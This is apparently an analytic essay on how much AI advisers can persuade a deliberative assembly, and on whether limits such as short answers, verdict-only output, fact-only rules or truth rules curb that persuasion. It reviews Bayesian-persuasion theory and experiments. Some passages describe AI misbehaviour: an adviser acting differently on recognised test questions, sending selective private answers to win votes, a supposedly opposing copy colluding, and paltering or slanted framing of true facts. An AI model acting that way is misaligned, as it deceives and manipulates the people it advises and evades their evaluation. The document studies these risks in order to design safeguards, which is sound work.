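With a third message, the adviser could name the right design every time, and the assembly would always fund it. Withholding that message therefore hurts the persuader at the 80% bar. At the 70% bar, it doesn't hurt the persuader, but the assembly loses information, because the adviser cannot name C when C is the right design and names A or B instead.

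Aybas and Turkel also prove a limit on how much one more message can help the sender in any problem of this kind. If the sender's worst outcome counts as zero, the extra message adds at most 2/(*k* − 1) of the value the sender already gets from *k* messages. The limit is 200% when *k* is 2, 50% when it is 5 and 20% when it is 11.

The proof starts by arranging the messages of the best scheme with *k* + 1 messages in a circle. Merging two neighbours gives a scheme with *k* messages, and there are *k* + 1 ways to do this. Each original message is left unmerged in *k* − 1 of them, so on average the merged schemes keep at least (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1) of the original value. The best scheme with *k* messages does at least as well as that average, and rearranging gives the bound.

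The bound is weak when *k* is very small, as it would be under a strict limit. At *k* = 2 it allows a third message to triple the persuader's success, and in some cases this happens. For example, if four designs have probabilities of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%, and the assembly requires 90% certainty, a persuader with two messages can get a design funded a third of the time, and one with three messages can do so every time. The bound is more informative about long lists. Removing one answer from a list of 12 reduces the persuader's value by at most a sixth, so trimming such a list one answer at a time limits persuasion only slowly.

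Aybas and Turkel cite Griffin and Tang's research on credit ratings as evidence that real senders overuse the top grade on a coarse scale. The research covered 916 collateralized debt obligations (bundles of debt sold in graded slices) issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, 75.5% of a deal was rated AAA, the top grade, while 63.4% qualified under the rating agency's own model. A sender that gives its top grade to as much debt as it can without losing buyers' trust could produce this gap, but so could optimism or pressure from clients.

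### When nothing holds the adviser to a rule

The prosecutor gets his 60% only because he has to follow a rule that the judge knows. If he could say whatever he liked, a situation economists call cheap talk, he would call every defendant guilty, she would ignore him, and he would get no convictions.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a sender can convey when its interests differ partly from the receiver's. In effect, the sender reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in, and closer interests allow more informative reports. For example, suppose the right budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1% of national income, the adviser always wants 0.1 percentage points more than is right, and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. The adviser can then credibly convey only whether the right budget is above or below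 0.3%, which is less than one bit of information about the budget, however long its report is. Members would choose 0.65% if told "above" and 0.15% if told "below". The cutoff is 0.3% because an adviser that knows the right figure is exactly 0.3% wants 0.4%, which is equally far from both choices.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as one using any other form of communication with the same rational receiver. So 60% is a ceiling for an assembly with those beliefs and that threshold. They also argue that commitment is fairly common. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone.

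An AI adviser falls in between. If its developer leaves the model unchanged during the deliberation, the assembly can estimate its rule by asking it many questions with known answers. But an adviser that recognises test questions may follow a different rule on the real question. Members also have more reason to act on a "yes" once they know how often it is right, and the adviser can exploit that.

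Members do worse if they don't know the adviser's rule. If they believe it is always right, it can get every project approved by saying "yes" every time. They would then decide correctly only 30% of the time, against 70% with no adviser. For this assembly, finding out how often the adviser approves projects that fail would help more than shortening its answers.

The model also assumes that everyone starts with the same belief, but 200 members won't. Suppose approval takes 101 votes, and the 101st most favourable member gives the project only a 20% chance of being good. A "yes" under the three-in-seven rule would raise her belief to 37%. To win her vote, the adviser would have to say "yes" to only one in four bad projects. If the project's real chance of being good is 30%, the chance of approval then falls to 47.5%.

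Private answers can do the reverse. Suppose all 200 members start out giving the project a 30% chance of success, and each votes according to the answer they hear. When the project would fail, the adviser can tell "yes" to 101 members chosen at random and "no" to the other 99. It can do this in up to about 85% of such cases and "yes" will still be convincing, which raises the chance of approval to 89%. This would not work if the answers were public or if members told each other what they had heard.

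It may also be hard to list the possible states of the world. A commenter on *bayesian persuasion*, an economist's forum post that connects the model with worries about persuasive AI, expects this to be practically impossible in most cases. The arithmetic covers the factual part of the assembly's question, but it covers the moral part, such as how much a future family's claim counts, only if members see themselves as uncertain about a right answer that the adviser might have evidence about.

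Some evidence suggests that training can make language models better at strategic persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to shift other models' opinions on disputed claims and rewarded them for moving the listener toward a target position. Stronger models achieved larger shifts, and training made a small model's performance comparable to that of large ones. But the listeners were themselves language models, and the 45 human participants only judged whether the listener's decisions looked reasonable. In training, the persuading model also learned the true state before it wrote and did not have to follow a rule announced in advance. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a model would find something like the prosecutor's three-in-seven rule, or whether people would follow it.

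### Advisers who want opposite things

Suppose a second adviser wants the assembly to reject the project. When the first adviser says "yes", the project is only 50% likely to work, so the second adviser gains by supplying evidence that shows whether it would work. The chance of approval then falls from 60% to 30%, which is the project's overall chance of working.

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) considers senders who can add information but can't remove what another has revealed. If their interests are directly opposed and their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the receiver's beliefs, complete disclosure is the only equilibrium in which they don't randomise. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for senders who run independent tests. When there are only two possible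 states, such as a project that works and one that doesn't, almost any real conflict of interest is enough to produce complete disclosure.

Competition between advisers can also reduce disclosure. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) describe two drug companies that can each either reveal how well their own drug works for each customer or reveal nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the better drug is more than 50% likely to work well. If both companies reveal, each sells to 34% of customers, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But a company that reveals alone sells to 20% while its silent rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent. If each could also publish evidence about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. An assembly comparing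 two projects should therefore let each adviser answer questions about both.

These models also assume that evidence takes no resources to produce, that the advisers speak at the same time, and that neither can obscure the other's answer with a large volume of text. If they take turns, one may stay silent because speaking would prompt the other to reveal something more damaging. A length limit does help with the volume problem, since an adviser limited to one word can't hide its rival's answer among hundreds of pages.

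But one-word answers also remove the evidence that makes competition between advisers informative. The disclosure results concern tests whose outcomes the receiver can see or verify. If two opposed advisers give only verdicts and no rule binds them, one will always say "yes" and the other always "no", and members will learn nothing from either. Members need at least one output that somebody can check, or a record of past answers that reveals each adviser's rule.

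*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) found that, among human players in a laboratory, two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did, and receivers earned more as a result, but the senders did not reveal everything.

An assembly also has to make sure that its advisers really oppose each other. The cheapest arrangement is to run two copies of one model and instruct them to take opposite sides. But if both copies actually favor the project, the one told to oppose it can leave a false "yes" unchallenged, and the chance of approval returns to 60%.

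## What happens to persuasion when answers are shortened or stripped of argument

The judge in the prosecutor example responds only to information, but real people may also respond to stories, warmth or the length of an answer. If these account for most of an adviser's influence, a rule that removes them would make the adviser much less persuasive. Several experiments have removed one element of the answers at a time and measured how persuasive they remained.

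### Taking away the facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Each model was told which position to argue for and given one of eight instructions on how to argue. The simplest instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's own moral values, or use deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens to them.

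Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the plain instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than any other instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing moved them less than the plain instruction did. Banning stories and moral appeals but allowing facts would therefore have left the most persuasive method in place.

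Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried removing the facts. They asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had an AI system restate it as a single claim. Participants rated their confidence in the claim from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4, which argued against it, and rated it again. The experiment included these five versions of the conversation:

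| Version of the conversation | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 argues with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
| Same, but people know it will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 has instructions to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 has instructions to be as short as possible while still persuasive | 137 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 may not use evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

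Only the last version differed detectably from the first. In that version, GPT-4 could still say the theory was false, but it could support this only with analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Even the 3.8-point drop may overstate the effect of these appeals, because in a second experiment, people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as firefighters, still lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

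That version removed reasoning along with facts, so it can't show which mattered more. Research on elections suggests that facts matter a great deal. Smithsonian Magazine reports that chatbots shifted voters' ratings of candidates by ten points on average before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Costello and colleagues, the same research found that chatbots were much less persuasive when they made no factual claims.

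The version that informed without trying to persuade is the closest to a facts-only adviser. GPT-4 dropped much of its rapport-building but kept its evidence, and it lowered belief about as much as before. A facts-only rule would therefore still allow evidence, the strongest influence on opinion that anyone has measured. The match isn't exact, because GPT-4 could still present counterarguments. A stricter adviser might be allowed to give the temperature of a fire but not to conclude that the theory is wrong. Even that adviser could slant its answer by choosing which true facts to give.

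Most of the influence in this experiment was probably good, since evidence contradicts many popular conspiracy theories. But the same method of persuasion would also work for a dishonest adviser, and the assembly can't ban it without losing most of what it wanted from an adviser.

### Shortening the answers

Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to the message length and pace of elite debaters, cutting its average message from 294 words to 55 and delaying each one by about 92 seconds. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies. The unrestricted AI moved their opinions by about 14 points, compared with people who had a neutral chat. The restricted AI moved them by 4.2 points less than the unrestricted one, a reduction of about 30%.

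Its conversations also contained fewer fact-checkable claims (statements specific enough to judge true or false), with the average falling from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People didn't leave the slower conversations early (they averaged 6.4 exchanges, against 6.5), so the AI must have made fewer claims in each exchange.

The restriction reduced the AI's persuasiveness to the level of the best humans in the study, 43 debaters who had already lost to the AI once and had then spent eight hours studying how it argued. The restricted AI and these coached debaters were equally persuasive, give or take about 1.7 points. An assembly with such an adviser would still have the equivalent of a top competitive debater talking privately to each of its 200 members. The restricted AI's effect of nearly 10 points was also larger than the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved in a later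 experiment in the series.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. Capping the length of answers while still delivering them instantly may not reduce persuasion by the same amount.

The conspiracy experiment seems to give a different result. Telling GPT-4 to be brief reduced its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588, yet belief fell slightly more than in the full version. This could be partly because the comparison wasn't very sensitive. It had an 80% chance of detecting a 6- or 7-point reduction in the persuasive effect, more than half the full effect, and would often miss a smaller one.

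But low sensitivity doesn't fully explain the difference between the two results. After adjusting for people's starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimated a 95% probability that the effect of shortening was between a loss of 1.5 points and a gain of 6.9. A 30% loss would be 3.3 points, which is outside that range.

The better explanation is that their cut was much milder. GPT-4 sent three messages in each conversation, so even the short version averaged nearly 200 words a message, more than three times as many as the AI held to the debaters' pace. The number of claims fell by only a third, from about 26 to 18, instead of by two-thirds. If each halving of the number of claims reduces the effect by the same share, the debate result implies a loss of about 19% per halving. Going from 26 claims to 18 would then reduce the effect by about 11%, or 1.2 points, which is within the range.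 This calculation is rough because it combines two subjects and two ways of counting claims, but it shows that both results can be right.

When GPT-4 had to be brief, it also dropped most of the friendliness from its messages but kept most of the evidence. A moderate length limit may therefore remove the least persuasive part of an answer, and limits may not reduce persuasion much until they force the adviser to leave out facts.

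A designer could also limit the adviser to a single reply. In the experiments on 707 issues, participants who read a 200-word message changed their views about 71% as much as those who talked with GPT-4o, and about 66% as much in a similar comparison with GPT-4.5. For conspiracy beliefs, one message tailored to the participant's theory had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, though the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 101%.

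All of these limits applied to a single short session, and the restricted AI's conversations lasted at most ten exchanges. An assembly member who consults the adviser for weeks could gather 37 claims in about three such conversations, so a cap on each message would delay the adviser's influence more than reduce it. To reduce persuasion by anything like the measured amount, the assembly would have to cap the total across conversations.

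### Why more claims go with more persuasion

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The pattern held among both the human and the AI groups. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly in how far they moved opinions.

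The earlier experiments on 707 issues found a similar pattern, in which each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, holding the AI to the debaters' pace, which cut 25 claims, should have reduced its persuasion by 7.5 points, but the drop was only 4.2. This suggests that later claims in a conversation add less persuasion than earlier ones.

Researchers didn't assign the number of claims directly, so these are associations. More claims might persuade people because each one adds a little, because a larger number makes it more likely that one will suit the listener, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case, whatever is on it. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

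Which explanation is right matters to a designer because it affects how well a cap on claims would work. If people respond to the length of the list, a cap weakens every adviser, however capable. But if persuasion depends on finding the one claim that suits a particular member, an adviser that knew her well enough could give that claim first and leave out the other 36. The models of 2025 showed little sign of this skill. Giving them information about the listener, such as age, politics and reasons for the initial opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. Matching the claim to the person may hardly matter, or those models may have been bad at it.

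Accuracy seems to matter surprisingly little to persuasion. In the debate experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. In the experiments on 707 issues, telling models to use facts and evidence made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

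False claims didn't make the models more persuasive, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So if the assembly's clerks checked every claim and deleted the false ones, they would protect members from errors, but they would reduce the adviser's influence mainly by leaving it with fewer claims. The adviser could then replace the deleted claims with true ones.

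### Taking away the reasons

An assembly worried about clever argument might allow AI advisers to give only verdicts, without reasons. In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this kind of advice on the footbridge dilemma (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025). In the dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill the stranger. They asked 1,269 participants in the US whether pushing him would be right.

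Before answering, each participant read advice either to push the stranger or to leave him alone. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw ChatGPT's argument for it. The experimenters told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

| Source and advice | Think pushing is right, advice with argument | Think pushing is right, advice without argument |
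|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT: don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser: push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser: don't push | 18% | 19% |

With ChatGPT as the named source, the gap between people told to push and people told not to was 43 percentage points when the advice included reasons and 54 when it was a bare verdict. Including an argument made no statistically significant difference to people's judgements in any of the four rows. Arguments could still have had an effect, but a rough calculation from the group sizes, using 95% intervals, suggests that they could have widened the gap by at most about 2 points for ChatGPT and about 11 for the moral adviser.

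The size of the gap is less certain. No group judged the dilemma without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how far either recommendation moved people from what they would have thought alone. The analysis also excluded anyone who couldn't later recall who had advised them and what the advice was. People who ignored the advice may have been more likely to forget it, and excluding them would make the gap look larger than it was.

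The arguments were also weak by current standards. ChatGPT wrote them in December 2022, and each was a few sentences long. Adding one to a verdict did not measurably increase the verdict's influence, but a page-long argument from a newer model might be much more persuasive.

Krügel and colleagues think people follow such advice because it offers an easy way out of a painful choice. Participants found reasoned advice more plausible than bare advice, but they weren't more likely to follow it. Those who followed advice attributed to ChatGPT also rated it more plausible than those who followed the same advice attributed to a moral adviser. The researchers suggest that people accept the advice first and justify it afterwards. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

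If the result carries over to the assembly, limiting the adviser to verdicts would preserve most of its influence but remove the reasons for its advice. Suppose the adviser recommends the century-long project because it has misread the cost as half the true figure. The assembly's clerks could catch the mistake if they saw the adviser's reasons, but a bare "approve" would give the assembly nothing to check.

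The number of claims in an answer can't easily explain why a bare verdict persuades people. A bare verdict contains no claims, and simply extending the debate results would predict almost no persuasion from even one claim. People are probably persuaded because they defer to the adviser or are relieved to have an answer, and limits on argument don't affect either.

The debate experiments would have understated the role of deference. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, so a reputation for being right could add little to the effect of what the AI said. In the conversations about conspiracy theories, people knew they were talking to an AI, and each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with 2.1 more points of belief change. People with low trust still changed their beliefs by almost 11 points, so deference added to the effect of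 the evidence but didn't replace it.

Other narrow kinds of output can also shift opinions. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, studied assistants that give an answer instead of a list of search results. Answers that shared the same bias shifted voting preferences by more than 65%. Simple masking reduced people's awareness of the bias almost to zero, but their opinions still shifted a lot.

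The 65% is probably an increase relative to the number of people who supported the favoured candidate beforehand, not a change in percentage points. Epstein (2024) calculates the increase that way in later work on several biased platforms. A candidate who started with 40 supporters out of 100 and gained 65% would then end up with 66.

Online quizzes that match voters to candidates raise the same concern with even less text. *Are online quizzes secretly changing your vote?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of 773 undecided US voters in which a rigged quiz increased the favoured candidate's support by between 51% and 95% of its original level. A restricted adviser might be allowed to give outputs like a match score, but users can't see how the quiz calculated it.

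Suggested text may also influence people who don't accept it. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* describes an experiment by Cornell researchers in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an autocomplete system suggested words that favoured one side. Their opinions moved toward that side by about 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, even when they didn't accept the suggestions. Warnings about possible bias made little difference. If members of an assembly draft speeches with an AI system's help, a rule covering only formal answers would miss part of the adviser's influence.

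Unlike these systems, the chatbot that Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested had no side to favour. They gave some Californian voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's 2024 referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on how they said they voted. So an AI adviser with a fixed source and no assigned position can inform voters without visibly pushing them towards one side, at least compared with reading similar material themselves.

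### Opinions, actions and the passage of time

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but an assembly cares about how its members vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI systems ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate page. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

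In that experiment, facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. They still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and step-by-step commitments. So a facts-only rule would leave the adviser with most of its power to get people to act.

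Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how far a strategy changed opinions and how many signatures it won. They compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The strategies seemed to change opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition and to win signatures mostly from people who already did. In an assembly where all 200 members have to vote, changing doubters' minds matters more than mobilising supporters, so the results on opinions are more relevant.

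Some facts do move people to act. When the AI in the debater series raised money for Save the Children, it was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a control group, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

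The effects on policy opinions also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants in the debater series rated their opinions again. The unrestricted AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The follow-up has no separate figure for the AI held to the debaters' pace.

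That decline is much larger than the 30% loss from shorter and slower messages. If the assembly had to wait several months after its last consultation before voting, the wait might reduce the adviser's influence more than a word limit would. But the follow-up measured people who mostly had one or a few short conversations, and the assembly's members might go back to the adviser or repeat its arguments to each other during the delay. Other effects have faded less. The shifts in moral judgement among the Hong Kong volunteers were still there after two weeks, and Costello and colleagues report that the reduction in conspiracy beliefs in an earlier experiment persisted for two months without substantial change.

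### Still far from a low-bandwidth oracle

Even the shortest conversations in these experiments were long by the standards of oracle design. The AI limited to 55 words per message sent about 330 bits in each message and roughly 2,100 bits in a conversation, about 100 times as many as the assembly's 20 public yes-or-no answers. The shortened conversations about conspiracy theories carried even more.

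The footbridge verdicts are the exception, because each could recommend only one of two actions and so carried one bit of advice. They suggest that advice can still influence people under a very tight limit, but the evidence comes from one hypothetical dilemma and a chatbot from 2022. None of the experiments measured how persuasion declines between 2,100 bits and one bit.

They also did not involve a superhuman persuader, the kind of adviser that proponents of restriction fear most. Such an adviser might choose its 55 words far better than any debater could, or people might trust its "yes" because it had answered correctly for years. In either case, it would probably lose less than 30% of its influence under the same limit, and the assembly would have to test its own adviser to find out how much less.

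## Allowing only facts: selection, order and wording

An adviser limited to facts can still use its most persuasive material, and it has many ways to present it. Suppose the assembly's clerks have established six facts about the project, of which the first three favour it and the last three count against it. The right-hand column shows how an adviser might word each fact if its maker wanted to build the project.

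| What the clerks established | A true version that favours approval |
|---|---|
| 1. Of 10 pilot schemes, 7 met their targets and 3 did not. | Most pilots met their targets. |
| 2. If the project works, it will help about 4 million of the 40 million people expected to live here in a century. | Millions of our descendants stand to benefit. |
| 3. The pilots cost 4% less than their budget. | The pilots came in under budget. |
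| 4. The project costs 1% of national income a year, a quarter of what the state spends on schools. | It costs just 1% of national income. |
| 5. The longest-running similar project is 30 years old. | A similar project has already run for decades. |
| 6. A later parliament could stop the project, but stopping in the first 40 years would forfeit all the benefits. | A later parliament could stop the project at any time. |

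A fact-checker would have no grounds to delete any line on the right. The fourth version adds the word "just" and omits the comparison with schools. The fifth is less precise because "decades" hides how far 30 years falls short of a century. The sixth omits the more important half of the fact. The adviser could also put the three favourable facts first, or change the emphasis by giving the pilots a paragraph and the cost half a line.

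An adviser that must report all six facts can still put them in 720 orders. If it can also choose between two approved wordings for each fact, it has 46,080 possible replies, or about 15.5 bits. That is most of the 20 bits needed to answer the assembly's 20 yes-or-no questions.

### Framing and paltering

Framing is the choice of wording, order and emphasis in presenting the same facts. Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) gave the best-known demonstration of its power. People were asked to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths.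 Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

In one group, 72% preferred the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people out of 600, compared with 22% of a second group, who were told that 400 would die. Both groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 means that 400 die. Both descriptions are accurate, and an adviser choosing between them sends at most one bit.

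Research on deception has a related idea called paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. It differs from lying because the statements are true, and from keeping quiet because the speaker says something to mislead. For example, an adviser is paltering if they say "A similar project has already run for decades" to suggest that such projects are known to last a century.

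Rogers and colleagues asked experienced negotiators on a Harvard course whether they paltered, and 52% admitted it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016). That figure deserves some caution because other researchers have questioned the data in several papers by Francesca Gino, one of Rogers's co-authors. Many Co-Authors, a project that documents who handled the data in her joint papers, covers this study in *Living #49*. The definition of paltering is useful whatever the true percentage.

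People can also mislead with true statements without meaning to or realising it, which *When intents to educate can misinform* calls inadvertent paltering. It may be impossible to establish what an AI adviser intends or realises. The test for steering avoids this problem because the evaluator only has to vary the adviser's goal.

### What models do with six fixed facts

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) varied the goal and compared what models wrote. Their benchmark has 160 invented scenarios, 20 in each of eight fields, including finance, healthcare, law and public policy. Each scenario describes someone facing a decision and gives six facts, three in favour and three against. The model writes a short summary to help that person decide.

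Each model wrote two summaries from the same facts, listed in the same shuffled order. For the neutral version, it was told to use only those facts. For the other version, it was given a role and a goal. In one scenario, it was an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted more families to join an insurance plan. It was never asked to deceive anyone or told how to pursue the goal.

Giannouris and colleagues scored both summaries on five measures and subtracted the neutral summary's score from the score of the one written with a goal. A positive result means that giving the model a goal shifted the summary toward that goal or, for precision, made it lose more numbers. They tested 12 model versions, counting some models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and for DeepSeek v4 with reasoning, which had the largest average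 shift.

| Measure | How the score works | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek v4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Emphasis | Text about favourable facts minus text about adverse ones, divided by the total | 0.015 | 0.068 |
| Order | Share of favourable–adverse pairs in which the favourable fact comes first | 0.061 | 0.171 |
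| Precision | Share of the supplied numbers that are missing | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Wording | Average rating of each mention, from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (for it) | 0.196 | 0.305 |

Three favourable and three adverse facts make nine pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact. DeepSeek's order score means that the favourable fact moved ahead of the adverse one in about one and a half of these pairs on average, compared with about half a pair for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's wording score is equivalent to about 30 in every 100 mentions moving one step in the goal's favour, for instance from neutral to favourable.

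The 12 models rarely dropped adverse facts. Their summaries included 99.6% of them when the models had no goal and 98.5% when they had one. Wording shifted significantly in all 12 models, order in 11 and emphasis in seven. A checker who only confirmed that every fact was present would have missed most of the slant.

In the insurance example, the neutral summary listed the most a family might have to pay in a year as $8,900, while the goal-given summary listed it as "just $8,900". The goal-given summary also described the lack of cover outside the plan's network, except in emergencies, as an "emergency safety net", and added that this kept premiums low, which was not among the six facts. Unlike the neutral instructions, the goal-given instructions had no rule against adding outside information. To check whether this difference explained the results, Giannouris and colleagues removed the rule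 from the neutral instructions for two small models. The shift in order became smaller but remained significant, and the shift in wording hardly changed.

The benchmark measures text, so it can't show how far a reader's decision would move. The closest evidence is a check in which two people read 50 pairs of summaries alongside the full list of facts. For the highest-scoring pairs, they said in 56% of judgements that the goal-given summary was the one that left a more favourable impression than the facts warranted. For the lowest-scoring pairs, the figure was 14%. The scores therefore track something people can notice when they have all the facts in front of them, which members of an assembly usually wouldn't have. Another language model rated the wording, and its ratings matched a human's in 79 of the 100 cases checked.

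The omission result may not apply to a real adviser. Six short facts fit easily into a summary, so a model has little need to leave any out. An adviser with thousands of facts about a project has to leave out nearly all of them.

Giannouris and colleagues also told two small models to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any. The models kept their goals, but the shift in wording fell by nearly two-thirds. The assembly should include such an instruction because it takes almost no effort. It may work less well on a model that acquired its goal in training, since the goals in this experiment came from instructions.

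### How much a truth rule would remove

A rule that allows only true statements will weaken persuaders if they depend on falsehoods, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and sometimes another participant. When the models argued for a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. Human and AI advisers made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%).

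That total includes conversations in which the adviser argued for the right answer and had no need to mislead. Even if all 51 came from the other half, they would make up only about 3% of it. A larger problem is that the coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading. The models' instructions also explicitly allowed false information, so the 1.4% describes persuaders who were free to lie and had little reason to restrict themselves to misleading truths.

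Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how requiring an AI to be truthful affects its ability to persuade. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When the model was allowed to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. When its instructions required accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points. The requirement did not significantly change how persuasively the model argued against the theories, nearly all of which were false.

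Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Even under the truth rule, 5.9% of the model's claims were clearly false, down from 22.8%, and these may account for some of the remaining persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the remaining persuasion to paltering. There is some support for this, since the quarter of truth-rule conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 5 points.

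A truth rule therefore restricts today's persuaders, at least when they argue for something false. It would probably restrict persuasion less in the assembly, because many true facts support each side of the assembly's question, while few support a false conspiracy theory.

Stronger persuaders might also adapt to the rule. On comparable questions, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5, while the share with false statements hardly changed. This compares only two models, but it suggests that the newer one would be better able to mislead people if it could no longer lie. Training can also lead a model to add claims that are hard to disprove. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models that compete for audiences, describes a sales pitch that made no claims about a product's materials before training.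 After training, the model's pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", which is too vague to prove false.

### When silence counts against the adviser

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that omission should be self-defeating. It applies when a sender can't lie but can stay silent, and the receiver knows what the sender could have revealed.

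Suppose a trial gave the project a score from 0 to 10, each equally likely. Members know that the adviser has seen the score and wants them to approve the project. If they took silence to mean an average score of 5, the adviser would reveal any score of 6 or more. Silence would then mean a score from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5, so the adviser would do better to reveal a 3, 4 or 5 too. That would leave 0, 1 and 2, which average 1, so the adviser would also reveal a 2 and, by the same reasoning, a 1. It therefore stays silent only if the score is 0, and members lose nothing because they know what its silence means.

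The argument fails when members don't know which facts exist. Suppose they think there is only a 50% chance that the adviser has seen the score. It may then be silent because it has no score to report, and a rational member who hears nothing expects a score of about 4.1. The adviser can therefore hide any score from 0 to 4, and a project that scored 0 looks nearly average. If members have never heard of the trial, they don't notice that the adviser is silent about it. People who consult an adviser because it knows more than they do are usually in this position.

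A length limit meant to weaken persuasion can cause the same problem. If the adviser may report only three of the six facts, the limit could explain why the other three are missing, so the assembly would find the omissions harder to interpret. The assembly can avoid this by asking for each fact by name or by allowing enough space for all six.

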